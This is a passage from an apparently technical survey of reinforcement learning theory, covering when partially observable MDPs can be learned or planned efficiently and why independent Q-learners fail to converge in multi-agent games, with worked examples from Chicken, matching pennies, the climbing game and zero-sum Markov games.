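The lock is hard because its display carries no information. Suppose that it instead shows a green light 55% of the time in the good state and 45% of the time in the bad state. The agent can now test one digit at a time. It enters the digits it already knows, adds a guess and watches the light. About 1,400 repetitions identify the correct digit with an error probability below 0.1%, so a code of 30 digits takes about 42,000 attempts instead of up to a billion. (For a code of 10 digits, trying all 1,024 codes is still quicker.)

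Liu and colleagues generalise this idea. In their simplest version, a POMDP is weakly revealing if any two mixtures of hidden states with no state in common produce different distributions of observations. The measure of this difference is κ, the smallest singular value of the matrix whose columns are the observation distributions of the hidden states. κ is 0.1 for the faint green light and 0 for the blank display.

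The condition covers mixtures of states because distinguishing individual states isn't enough. Suppose the hidden state consists of two bits, and each observation identifies one bit, chosen at random, and gives its value. Any two of the four states then produce different distributions of observations. But an even mixture of 00 and 11 produces each of the four possible observations a quarter of the time, and so does an even mixture of 01 and 10. If the reward depends on whether the bits match, a single observation may give no information about whether they do.

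Liu and colleagues' algorithm keeps every model that fits the data almost as well as the best one. In each episode, it finds the model in this set with the highest predicted return, follows the optimal policy for that model, and adds the result to its data. If the policy's true expected return is lower than predicted, the new data tend to rule the model out. After enough episodes, choosing at random among the policies used so far gives an expected return within ε of the optimum. The number of episodes that suffices is polynomial in the numbers of states, actions, observations and steps and in 1/κ, and is proportional to 1/ε² up to logarithmic factors.

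This bound limits only the amount of data. A naive search for the most promising model takes time exponential in HS²A + HSO, where H is the number of steps and S, A and O are the numbers of hidden states, actions and observations. With 10 states, 10 observations, 4 actions and 20 steps, HS²A + HSO equals 10,000.

Some dependence on κ is unavoidable. Liu and colleagues construct POMDPs in which any algorithm needs at least on the order of 1/(κH) or A^(H−1) episodes, whichever is smaller. As κ shrinks and observations reveal less about the state, learning takes more episodes, until brute-force search does just as well.

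If there are more hidden states than possible observations, one observation can't distinguish all mixtures of hidden states, but a sequence of m observations might. If it does, the algorithm still works, with a number of episodes polynomial in A^m, where A is the number of actions. Liu and colleagues also prove that A^(m−1) episodes can be necessary. With four actions, that is 16 episodes for m = 3 and 262,144 for m = 10, so the result is useful only if the relevant information arrives within a few steps.

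### Observable POMDPs

Golowich and colleagues sought a condition that would also make planning easier. They noticed that one of the hardness constructions from 1987 gives the agent no observations about the hidden state at all, so they required observations to be at least somewhat informative. A POMDP is ω-observable if, for any two beliefs b and b′,

‖P_b − P_b′‖₁ ≥ ω ‖b − b′‖₁

Here P_b is the distribution of the observation when the hidden state has distribution b, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences. The condition requires the observation distributions for any two beliefs to differ by at least ω times as much as the beliefs themselves. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has ω = 0.5. The two-room sensor, which is right 85% of the time, has ω = 0.7, and the faint light on the lock has ω = 0.1. This condition is closely related to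 the single-step weakly revealing condition. Liu and colleagues show that each condition's constant bounds the other's up to factors that depend on the numbers of states and observations.

Observability makes the belief forget its starting point at a known rate. If one observer starts with the correct belief and another with a uniform one, Golowich and colleagues prove that the expected difference between them after t steps is at most S(1 − ω⁴)^t. This holds for any transitions and any policy. A planner can therefore use a window of recent actions and observations in place of the full history, and find a policy within ε of the optimum in time

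H(OA)^(C log(SH/ε)/ω⁴)

where C is a constant. For a fixed ω, this is quasi-polynomial.

The bound is far from practical. In the two-room problem, it guarantees a difference below 0.01 only after 20 steps, although a few consistent readings are usually enough. With two actions and two observations, there are about 10¹² windows of length 20. With ω = 0.1, the same guarantee requires about 53,000 steps.

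Golowich and colleagues also prove that polynomial time is impossible even for a constant ω, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This hypothesis is a widely used conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT requires exponential time. Under the same hypothesis, planning can take more than quasi-polynomial time if only individual states, rather than all beliefs, have to produce different observations.

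*Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) extends the result to learning. Its algorithm estimates an MDP whose states are windows of recent actions and observations. To estimate it well, the agent has to explore every hidden state it can reach, without seeing which state it is in. The algorithm therefore looks for a small set of policies whose observation distributions can be combined, with bounded weights, to give the observation distribution of any other policy. Because observations carry information about states, a random mixture of these policies also tends to visit the hidden states that other policies can reach.

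Early estimates of the MDP may be wrong, so the algorithm repeats the process. Each round either yields a good model or finds a hidden state that earlier rounds had missed at some time step, so the algorithm needs at most about S × H rounds. Its running time and the number of samples it uses are both quasi-polynomial. Golowich and colleagues left open whether a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm could succeed with only a polynomial number of samples.

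Other researchers assume exponentially fast filter stability directly. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) notes that this assumption gives quasi-polynomial bounds for methods closer to practice, including the finite-window Q-learning of the previous section.

### Decodable POMDPs

Dobson and colleagues show that planning doesn't require the influence of the initial belief to fade over time. They call a POMDP ρ-decodable if some possibly randomized rule guesses the hidden state correctly from the current observation with probability at least ρ, whatever the true state is. If ρ is high enough, at least one of the rule's last few guesses is almost certainly correct.

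The planner doesn't know which guess was correct. It therefore keeps the recent actions, observations and guesses, along with a probability for how long ago the last correct guess occurred. For each possible time, it starts from the guessed state and updates the belief using what has happened since. The resulting planning time is

(AOSH/ε)^(C log(H/ε)/ρ)

up to constants inside the base and the logarithm. For a fixed ρ, this is quasi-polynomial. For ρ = 0.85 and ε = 0.1, their choice of window is 42 steps for an episode of 1,000 steps. For an episode of 20 steps, the formula gives 23, so the planner would have to keep the whole history.

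Every ω-observable POMDP is also (ω²/9)-decodable, so the new condition covers more problems. It is also easier to check, because a linear programme finds the best ρ in polynomial time, whereas finding the best ω is NP-hard. Dobson and colleagues disclose that ChatGPT suggested the main proof strategy for a narrower class of POMDPs, and that they then generalised and simplified it.

However, decodability doesn't make learning easy. The combination lock with a blank display has only two hidden states, so a random guess of the state is right half the time. The lock is therefore ½-decodable, but learning its code still takes exponentially many attempts.

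### Block MDPs

A block MDP satisfies a much stronger condition, that each observation can come from only one hidden state, so the current observation determines the state. A state may still produce many different observations. For example, a robot's camera may produce a different image each time the robot visits the same room, but never an image that could come from another room.

Liu and colleagues point out that block MDPs are technically fully observable. If the number of observations is small, tabular Q-learning can treat each observation as a state. Block MDPs also satisfy the weakly revealing condition with κ at least 1/√O, so a polynomial number of samples is enough for them.

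But this bound grows with the number of possible observations. A black-and-white image of 10 × 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible values, so neither the bound nor a table with one entry per observation is useful. Most work on block MDPs therefore assumes that the learner starts with a class of candidate functions, such as decoders that map observations to states. This makes it possible to learn from rich observations with a feasible amount of data, but computation remains a problem.

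In a related class of problems, the last k observations and actions determine the state. The known algorithms for this class need samples and time exponential in k.

### Seeing the state during training

A robot trained in a simulator must rely on its sensors once deployed, but the true state is available during training. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyses two common ways to use this information.

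In expert distillation, an expert that sees the state learns a good policy, and a student that sees only observations learns to imitate it. This can fail even with unlimited data. Suppose a delivery robot chooses between a short road and a long one. The short road gives a reward of 1 when it is clear, which is half the time, and 0 when it is blocked. The long road always gives a reward of 0.9. The robot's sensor detects whether the short road is clear with 85% accuracy.

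The expert takes the short road exactly when it is clear. A student that matches the expert's choices as closely as its sensor allows takes the short road 85% of the time after a "clear" reading and 15% of the time after a "blocked" one. It earns about 0.82 on average, less than the 0.9 it would earn by always taking the long road. The expert never has to weigh the risk of being wrong, so the student doesn't learn to either. Cai and colleagues prove that, for any ω below 1, there are one-step ω-observable problems where distillation loses almost (1 − ω)/4, with rewards between 0 and 1.

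Distillation works under the deterministic filter condition, which requires the previous state, the last action and the new observation to determine the new state exactly. The student can then learn, with polynomially many samples and in polynomial time, to track the state and apply the expert's policy to it. The combination lock meets this condition because its transitions are deterministic.

The other approach, asymmetric actor-critic, gives the critic access to the state while the actor uses only the history. The critic needs the history too, because using the state alone biases the actor's gradients. Cai and colleagues show that the standard algorithm can require a super-polynomial number of samples in observable POMDPs, under common complexity assumptions. The algorithm does little computation per episode, so a problem that needs a lot of computation also requires many episodes. Their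 modified version learns an approximate belief from the visible states and updates the policy for all short histories at once, so the number of samples no longer has to grow with the amount of computation.

The table compares what researchers have proved with and without access to the state during training:

| Class | State hidden during training | State visible during training |
|---|---|---|
| All POMDPs | Exponential samples in the worst case | Polynomial samples, but planning remains PSPACE-hard |
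| Observable, with ω fixed | Quasi-polynomial samples and time | Polynomial samples, quasi-polynomial time |
| Last k steps determine the state | Samples and time exponential in k | Polynomial samples and time |
| Block MDPs | Computationally harder than supervised learning, without further assumptions | Polynomial samples and time |

The first row holds even if the simulator reveals the states only after each episode ends. The agent can then estimate the transition and observation probabilities by counting, but it still has to solve the resulting POMDP.

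## Why several Q-learners lose the single-agent guarantee

The convergence theorem for Q-learning no longer applies once a second learner is added, even if every agent sees the full state and stores its Q-values in a table. These conditions rule out hidden information and function approximation as the cause.

### Fixed opponents leave an ordinary MDP

In a Markov game, let agent i learn while the others follow fixed policies that depend only on the current state. Write π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) for the probability that the others choose the joint action a₋ᵢ in state s. Agent i's expected rewards and transition probabilities are then averages over what the others might do:

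r_i(s, a_i) = Σ_a₋ᵢ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) R_i(s, a_i, a₋ᵢ)

P_i(s′ | s, a_i) = Σ_a₋ᵢ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) T(s′ | s, a_i, a₋ᵢ)

Neither average depends on time or on earlier events, so together they define an MDP in which the others' random choices are another source of noise. Under the usual conditions, Q-learning converges to the optimal action values of this MDP, and the greedy policy for those values is a best response to the others' policies.

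In the game of Chicken from the first section, suppose the column driver stays on course half the time. The row driver then earns 3.5 on average by staying on course and 4 by leaving it. A Q-learner that maximizes only the current round's reward (γ = 0) learns to leave, even with no model of the other driver.

For the guarantee to hold, the other agents' policies must depend only on the state that the learner sees. An opponent that always copies the learner's previous action follows a fixed rule, but the state may not record that action. If it doesn't, the learner has the hidden-state problem described in the earlier sections, and adding its own last action to the state solves it.

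### What changes when the others learn

If the other agents update their policies, r_i and P_i change while agent i is learning. The Bellman operator at time t, H_t, is still a contraction with exactly one fixed point, but that fixed point, a table of Q-values, changes over time. The single-agent proof measures error as the distance to one unchanging table and shows that this error shrinks round after round. When the table changes, an update can bring the estimates closer to the current table but further from the next one.

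In Chicken, if the column driver's probability of staying rises from 10% to 50%, the row driver's correct value for staying falls from 6.3 to 3.5 and the correct value for leaving falls from 5.6 to 4, so leaving becomes the better action. *A Comprehensive Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Buşoniu, Babuška and De Schutter, 2008) concludes that this non-stationarity invalidates the convergence properties of most single-agent algorithms.

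The classical step sizes can make matters worse. Suppose the row driver has updated its entry for staying 1,000 times with step size 1/k, while the column driver stayed 10% of the time. The column driver then switches to always staying. The row driver has to crash about 125 times before its estimate for staying falls below 5.6, its old estimate for leaving. With a constant step size of 0.1, two crashes are enough, but the estimates never stop fluctuating. Shrinking steps average out noise by giving old data a lasting influence, but here the old data come from before the column driver changed its behavior.

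If the others' policies settled, the operator would settle too, and agent i's table could converge. But each of the others needs the same assumption about its own partners, so the argument is circular. *Asynchronous Decentralized Q-Learning* (2023) describes how designers can avoid this circularity by making the agents hold their policies fixed for agreed periods. Each agent then faces an ordinary MDP for long enough to estimate its values, but the agents have to coordinate the timing of their policy changes.

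Q-learners can still coordinate without the single-agent guarantee. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) tested two independent Q-learners in a game that pays both of them 10 if they choose the same action and nothing otherwise. The learners coordinated quickly, and each of the two solutions emerged in about half of the 100 trials. Some classes of game have their own convergence proofs, which the next section covers. For example, *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) gives a convergent rule for independent agents in the two classes named in its title.

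### Cycling in matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Let x be the first player's probability of heads minus its probability of tails, and let y be the same for the second player. The first player's expected gain is xy and the second player's is −xy. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where both play heads half the time.

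Suppose that each player repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that increases its own expected gain. With a step size of 0.1 and simultaneous moves, the updates are:

x ← x + 0.1y

y ← y − 0.1x

Each step is a sensible response to the other player's current policy. But squaring and adding the new values gives

(x + 0.1y)² + (y − 0.1x)² = 1.01(x² + y²)

so every step takes the pair further from equilibrium. Over 100 steps the distance grows by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64. The pair also turns around the equilibrium, completing a circle roughly every 63 steps. The table starts from x = 0.1 and y = 0:

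| Steps | Distance of the current policies from equilibrium | Distance of the average policies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.026 |
| 200 | 0.27 | 0.012 |
| 300 | 0.44 | 0.015 |
| 400 | 0.73 | 0.020 |

After about 470 steps, one player reaches a bound, where it always shows the same side. If the players cut short any step that would cross a bound, they keep circling, and their distance from equilibrium never falls below 1 again.

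The updates keep the average policies close to equilibrium. Each change in x is 0.1 times the current y, so over T steps that stay within the bounds, the average of y is (x_T − x₀)/(0.1T), where x₀ and x_T are the first and last values of x. Since x can't move by more than 2, this average is at most 20/T in size. The players' long-run frequencies would therefore look close to equilibrium, but an opponent could still exploit the policy in use after 400 steps.

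Shrinking the steps in the classical way doesn't stop the cycling. If the step size at step k is α_k, each step multiplies the squared distance by 1 + α_k². When the squares α_k² have a finite sum, the product of these factors is finite, so the distance levels off above its starting value. With α_k = 1/k, it ends up about 1.9 times as large as at the start. The players never stop circling, because the step sizes themselves sum to infinity. In a single-agent problem, the same step-size conditions let the contraction remove the error. The players' joint update has no contraction, so smaller steps only slow the outward drift.

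These players adjust probabilities directly, whereas greedy Q-learners can only jump between heads and tails.

Averaging doesn't always help either. Fictitious play, introduced in the first section, has each player best-respond to the other's past action frequencies. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2022), in *Independent learning in stochastic games*, point out that its players wrongly assume a stationary opponent, which is also the mistake of independent Q-learners. In two-player zero-sum games the frequencies converge to an equilibrium anyway, but in 1964 Lloyd Shapley constructed a game with three actions per player in which they don't:

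| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row 3** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

From row 1 and column 1, the column player prefers column 2, then the row player prefers row 2, and so on through six outcomes and back to the start. Each stretch of unchanged play lasts longer than the one before, so the frequencies keep swinging instead of settling at one third each. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) describes the same cycle for the replicator dynamic, a standard model of gradual adaptation. Players can do better on a cycle than at an equilibrium. In Shapley's game, they earn a total of 1 per round on the cycle, compared with 2/3 at the equilibrium.

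### Settling on a poor joint action

Cycling in matching pennies comes from opposed interests, but learners with identical interests can fail too. Claus and Boutilier's climbing game pays both agents the same amount:

| | Column A | Column B | Column C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Row C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The highest payoff for both agents is 11, but early in training each explores almost at random. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) calculates the row agent's expected payoff against a uniformly random partner as −6.33 for A, −5.67 for B and 1.67 for C. The row agent therefore learns to prefer C. By the fixed-opponent argument, these estimates are exactly right for a partner that always acts at random, but they are a poor guide to what the two agents could achieve together.

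Claus and Boutilier followed the agents from their starting choice of C and C, which gives a reward of 5. While the column agent keeps choosing C, the row agent discovers that B gives 6. Once the row agent has moved to B, the column agent finds that B gives 7. They stay there because either of them would lose by moving alone, and both would have to switch to A together to reach 11. If the column agent's only alternative to A is B, the row agent gains by choosing A only when the column agent chooses A more than 73% of the time, and occasional exploration produces A far less often than that.

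Claus and Boutilier also stated a convergence theorem for games with one state and identical rewards. It says that the probability of the agents playing an equilibrium approaches 1 if step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, the agents keep trying every action, and exploration fades out. Their argument for it is informal, and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: A Critical Survey* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2003) describes the claim as a conjecture. Even if the claim holds, it allows runs to end at the outcome worth 7, because that outcome is an equilibrium.

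Matignon and colleagues ran 500 trials of several algorithms, each with the best exploration schedule they could find. They also used Claus and Boutilier's penalty game. In that game the agents get 10 for either of two matching choices, a penalty for mixing those two up, and 2 for both choosing a safe third action. The table gives the share of trials that ended at the best joint action:

| Algorithm | Penalty game, penalty 0 | Penalty game, penalty −100 | Climbing game |
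|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 100% | 97% | 16% |
| Optimistic Q-learning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Optimistic learners raise a Q-table entry after a good result and never lower it after a bad one, on the assumption that their partner caused the bad result by exploring. Hysteretic learners do lower entries, but more slowly than they raise them. Optimism works only when rewards are predictable. In a version of the climbing game where the outcome worth 7 gives a reward of either 14 or 0 with equal probability, an optimistic learner keeps 14 as its estimate, which is higher than the 11 for the best outcome. Its success rate falls to 7%, compared with 82% for hysteretic learners.

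The 97% for ordinary Q-learning in the penalty game also depends on careful tuning. The learners used softmax exploration with a "temperature" that starts at 5,000 and shrinks by a fixed factor each round. A high temperature makes choices nearly random. After 3,000 rounds, the success rates were:

| Factor per round | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials ending at a best joint action | 0% | 62% | 84% | 97% | 73% |

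With a decay factor of 0.9, the temperature falls below 1 in about 80 rounds, and the agents settle on actions using value estimates they formed while their partner was acting at random. With a factor of 0.998, the temperature is still about 12 at the end of the trial, which is high compared with rewards of at most 10. Each agent's exploration is part of the other's environment, so it changes the values the other is trying to learn. In a single-agent MDP, both schedules might waste time, but exploration wouldn't change those values.

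This problem grows with the number of agents. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, the chance that at least one is exploring is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1, that is 19% with two agents and 41% with five. In an extended penalty game with predictable rewards, Matignon and colleagues found that well-tuned independent Q-learners succeeded in every trial with two to five agents. When the rewards for the safe choice were random, the learners succeeded in 98% of trials with three agents but only 6% with four. They had to distinguish chance in the game from changes in their partners' behaviour, and their own rewards don't show which is which.

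The same difficulty appears in games with several states. In one test, the first agent could either take a safe reward or lead the pair to a state where both had to choose the same action. With no penalty for a mismatch, independent Q-learning found the best policy in all 200 trials. With a penalty of −100, it did so in 6% of trials. The agents' failure to coordinate in the second state lowered that state's value, so the first agent learned to avoid it.

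Observing the partner's actions doesn't solve this by itself. Claus and Boutilier also tested joint-action learners, which keep a value for every combination of actions and estimate how often the partner chooses each action. In the simple game with rewards of 10, they did only slightly better than independent learners. They learn which combination is best, but they choose actions by averaging these values over the partner's past behaviour, which gives much the same values as independent learning. They can also adapt slowly after long experience, because it takes many new observations to change an estimate based on thousands of old ones.

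Independent learning can still be useful without finding the best outcome. Matignon and colleagues simulated a surface of 270 actuators, each with its own Q-learner, that push an object towards a goal. After 300 trials, the actuators took about 20 steps to get it there, though three would have been enough without random errors. But the learned policies remained unstable.

### Nash-Q and the choice of target

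A different response is to change the learning rule so that it takes the other agents into account. Each agent keeps a table Q_i(s, a) over joint actions, and uses the values of the next state to define a one-step game, called a stage game. Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, replace the maximum in the Q-learning target with agent i's payoff at a Nash equilibrium of that game:

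Q_i(s, a) ← Q_i(s, a) + α [ r_i + γ Nash_i(Q₁(s′), …, Q_n(s′)) − Q_i(s, a) ]

Computing the equilibrium is more demanding than independent learning because an agent needs estimates of everyone's values and must therefore observe the others' actions and rewards. The tables are also much bigger. With seven agents and six actions each, independent learners store 42 values per state in total, while one table over joint actions has 279,936.

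Including the other agents' actions in the Q-table removes one source of non-stationarity, because the reward and next state then depend only on quantities the table records. But the update target now uses an equilibrium payoff instead of a maximum, and a game can have several equilibrium payoffs. If the next state is a game of Chicken, the row driver's equilibrium payoff is 7, 2 or about 4.67, so the target depends on which equilibrium the algorithm selects. Agents that select different equilibria learn the values of different joint policies.

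Even when the equilibrium is unique, a small change in one agent's Q-table can cause a large change in another agent's equilibrium value. Suppose that only the column agent has a choice in state s′. The row agent gets 10 if the column agent goes left and 0 if it goes right. The column agent's own table has 5 for left and 4.99 for right, so it goes left and the row agent's equilibrium payoff is 10. If learning raises the column agent's entry for right by 0.02, to 5.01, it goes right and the row agent's payoff drops to 0.

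The contraction proof for an MDP relies on the fact that if two tables differ by at most d, their maxima also differ by at most d. The example violates the corresponding statement for equilibrium payoffs, and no rule for selecting equilibria can repair it, since each version of the game has only one. (In a two-player zero-sum game such a jump is impossible, because an agent that is nearly indifferent has an opponent that is nearly indifferent too. Minimax-Q, a method in the next section, relies on this.)

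Hu and Wellman's first proof, from 1998, assumed a contraction. Michael Bowling gave a counterexample to that step in *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2000), along with stronger assumptions under which it holds. In the form that Shoham and colleagues describe, one of two conditions has to hold at every stage game that arises during learning:

- The game has a global optimum, which is a joint action that gives every agent its highest possible payoff.
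- The game has a saddle point, which is an equilibrium where no agent loses if the others deviate.

Both conditions make the target well behaved. With a global optimum, for example, each agent's equilibrium payoff is the largest entry in its own table, so the target is an ordinary maximum again. Chicken meets neither condition, because no outcome gives both drivers their highest payoff of 7, and at each equilibrium a driver can lose if the other deviates.

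The conditions must hold for the estimated values throughout training, including the inaccurate early ones, as well as for the final game. Shoham and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that a game will satisfy them throughout, and they consider this hard to check in advance. They also argue that the conditions cover little beyond games that closely resemble zero-sum or common-payoff ones. Correlated-Q learning instead uses a correlated equilibrium in the target. *Correlated Q-Learning* (Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich, 2005) proves that certain variants converge, but again only for zero-sum and common-interest games.

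Yet the conditions aren't necessary for convergence. Hu and Wellman tested Nash-Q on two grid games whose stage games violated them. Learning always converged in the first game, which has a single set of equilibrium action values, but sometimes failed to converge in the second, which has three. In both games, Nash-Q learners were more likely than single-agent Q-learners to find a jointly optimal path.

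Correct values also don't determine how agents should play. In the penalty game, the two best outcomes both give a reward of 10, and agents that know the whole reward table can still aim for different ones. Shoham and colleagues object that Nash-Q needs some outside authority to coordinate this choice, although the agents were supposed to learn to coordinate.

### When action values don't determine the equilibrium

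In an MDP, an agent that knows the exact optimal action values can act optimally by picking any action with the highest value. *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005) proves that exact action values may not be enough to determine the agents' equilibrium policies in a Markov game, even when the game has only one stationary equilibrium, meaning one in which the policies depend on the current state alone, and the values are those of that equilibrium.

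Their example has two states and two players who take turns. In state 1 only Player 1 acts, and in state 2 only Player 2 does. The player whose turn it is can "keep", which leaves the game in the same state, or "send", which moves it to the other state. The discount factor is 3/4. The second column of the table gives the original rewards. The third gives a modified version with different rewards but the same action values at equilibrium:

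| | Original game | Modified game | Equilibrium action values in both games |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State 1, keep** | 1, 0 | 1, 0.25 | 4, 4 |
| **State 1, send** | 0, 3 | 0.25, 3 | 4, 6 |
| **State 2, keep** | 3, 1 | 3.25, 1 | 7, 4 |
| **State 2, send** | 0, 0 | 0, 0.25 | 3, 4 |
| **Player 1 sends with probability** | 2/3 | 1/2 | |
| **Player 2 sends with probability** | 5/12 | 1/2 | |

Each pair gives Player 1's number first. Neither game has an equilibrium in which both players follow a deterministic stationary policy. If Player 1 always sends, Player 2 does best to send. Player 1 then prefers to keep, so Player 2 also prefers to keep, and Player 1 prefers to send again. The equilibrium must therefore be random, even though the players take turns and see everything.

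At equilibrium, both of Player 1's actions in state 1 are worth 4, so any mixture of them is equally good for Player 1. But Player 2 is indifferent in state 2 only if Player 1 sends with exactly the right probability, which is 2/3 in one game and 1/2 in the other. An algorithm that uses only the last column can't determine which probability is right, because that column is the same for both games. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that every game of this type has a counterpart with the same last column but a different equilibrium probability.

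The missing information is in the values of the states. In state 2, Player 1 gets 7 if Player 2 keeps and 3 if it sends, so the state is worth 7 − 4q to Player 1 when Player 2 sends with probability q. That value is 5.33 in the original game and 5 in the modified one, which gives q = 5/12 and q = 1/2. Zinkevich and colleagues mention storing both kinds of values as a possible way round the problem, but knew of no existing algorithm that did so. Their theorem therefore concerns methods that derive a stationary policy from action values alone. (A later section covers impossibility results that apply to much broader classes of learning rules.)

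They also examined what happens when value iteration, the exact sweeps from the tabular proof, runs on these games with each player choosing its better action. In the original game, starting from zero, the sweeps settle into a cycle of length five:

| Sweep in the cycle | Player 1's choice in state 1 | Player 2's choice in state 2 | Player 1's value of state 1 | Player 2's value of state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
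| 1 | Keep | Keep | 5.59 | 4.49 |
| 2 | Keep | Keep | 5.19 | 4.37 |
| 3 | Send | Keep | 6.10 | 4.28 |
| 4 | Send | Send | 6.82 | 4.71 |
| 5 | Keep | Send | 6.12 | 4.66 |

Both of these state values are 4 at the stationary equilibrium. The sweeps use the exact rewards and transitions, so neither sampling noise nor poor exploration causes the cycle. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that when the values start at zero in this game, no rule for selecting equilibria makes them converge to the stationary equilibrium's values.

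If the players follow the cycle's five pairs of choices in reverse order and then repeat them, neither can gain by deviating at any point. Zinkevich and colleagues call this a cyclic equilibrium. The order reverses because each sweep computes values for acting one step earlier than the sweep before it. To use this equilibrium, the players need a shared clock, and the designer has to keep every policy in the cycle, not only the last.

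In 26% of random games with simultaneous moves, ten states and three actions per player, none of the eight tested versions of value iteration reached a stationary equilibrium. When cycles also counted as success, a single version succeeded about 99% of the time.

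## Games in which learning is proved to converge

The single-agent proof requires a fixed target and an operator that brings every estimate closer to it. When agents adapt to each other, neither is guaranteed, but some classes of game have structure that still makes a proof possible. In a two-player zero-sum game, each state has a unique value, and an operator still brings every estimate closer to it. In a potential game, an agent that improves its own return also raises a function shared by all the agents. Where neither structure exists, researchers have proved convergence to weaker targets. All the agents in this section observe the state.

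### Shapley's operator and minimax-Q

In a one-step zero-sum game, Player 1 chooses a row of a matrix M, Player 2 chooses a column, and the corresponding entry is Player 1's payoff. The value of the game, val(M), is the largest expected payoff that Player 1 can guarantee by randomising over rows, whatever Player 2 does. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, Player 2 can also prevent Player 1 from getting a higher expected payoff. The game may have several equilibria, but they all give Player 1 the same expected payoff, so the learners' targets don't depend on which equilibrium each learner selects. One of the problems with Nash-Q was that learners could select equilibria with different payoffs.

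The value also can't jump when the payoffs change slightly. Suppose that no entry of M differs from the corresponding entry of M′ by more than d. Player 1 can take the mixture that secures val(M) in M and use it in M′. Against any column, its expected payoff is an average of entries that are at most d lower than before, so it still secures at least val(M) − d. The same argument with the matrices swapped gives the other direction:

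|val(M) − val(M′)| ≤ max_{a,b} |M(a, b) − M′(a, b)|

The maximum in the Bellman operator has the same property, and the contraction proof for an MDP used nothing else about it. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley replaced the maximum with the value of a matrix game:

(Tv)(s) = val[ r(s, a, b) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a, b) v(s′) ]

The bracket is a matrix with one entry for each pair of actions a and b. If two value tables v and v′ differ by at most d in any state, their matrices differ by at most γd in any entry, and so do the values of the matrix games. Shapley's operator T is therefore a contraction with factor γ, and its fixed point gives the equilibrium value of every state.

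As an example, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins 2 if both show heads, and the game then ends. It wins 1 if both show tails and loses 1 if the coins differ, and in those cases they play again. With γ = 0.9 and a start from zero, Shapley's iteration gives:

| Sweep | Value to Player 1 | Player 1's probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 40.0% |
| 2 | 0.35 | 41.5% |
| 3 | 0.46 | 42.7% |
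| 4 | 0.54 | 43.6% |
| Limit | 0.75 | 46.2% |

The first sweep solves a single round in isolation. Later sweeps account for the chance that the game continues, which changes both the value and the right mixture.

Minimax-Q, which Michael Littman introduced in 1994, is to Shapley's iteration what Q-learning is to exact Bellman sweeps. Each player keeps a table over joint actions and updates it from samples:

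Q(s, a, b) ← Q(s, a, b) + α [ r + γ val(Q(s′)) − Q(s, a, b) ]

where Q(s′) is the matrix of entries for the next state. As Ozdaglar and colleagues state the theorem, the table converges almost surely to the equilibrium values if every joint action in every state comes up infinitely often and the step sizes meet the two classical conditions. The final table is also enough to play well. Each player solves the matrix game at the current state and uses the resulting mixture, which avoids the gap between values and policies in Zinkevich and colleagues' general-sum examples.

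Minimax-Q assumes that the game is zero-sum, and the learner must observe its opponent's actions and solve a small linear programme at every step. It also learns the safe policy even against a weak opponent that it could exploit.

### Learning without seeing the opponent

*Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (Sayin, Zhang and Leslie, 2021) removes these requirements. Each player sees only the state, its own actions and its own rewards. The player doesn't need to know that the game is zero-sum, or even that there is an opponent.

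Player i keeps a table q_i(s, a) over its own actions and a separate estimate v_i(s) of each state's value. It acts by a softmax policy π_i with temperature τ. After each step it makes two updates:

q_i(s, a) ← q_i(s, a) + (α/π_i(a | s)) [ r_i + γ v_i(s′) − q_i(s, a) ]

v_i(s) ← v_i(s) + β [ Σ_a π_i(a | s) q_i(s, a) − v_i(s) ]

Dividing by π_i(a | s) compensates for rare actions being updated less often. An action the player picks 10% of the time gets steps ten times as large, so on average all the entries for a state move at the same speed.

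The step size β must shrink faster than α, so that values change ever more slowly relative to policies. With α = 1/k^0.6 and β = 1/k^0.9 at a state's k-th visit, the policy step is 16 times as large as the value step after 10,000 visits and 63 times as large after a million. The values hardly move while the policies adjust, so the players face almost the same one-step game each time they return to a state. Softmax learners of this kind settle in a one-step zero-sum game. The policies therefore stay nearly settled as the values change, and v_i moves towards the value of the current matrix game. This is a noisy step of Shapley's iteration, which is a contraction, so the values converge.

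Because the players estimate values separately, their two estimates for a state may not sum to zero during training, in which case the one-step game they are playing is not quite zero-sum. Ozdaglar and colleagues describe how the proof deals with this by showing that the sum shrinks to zero.

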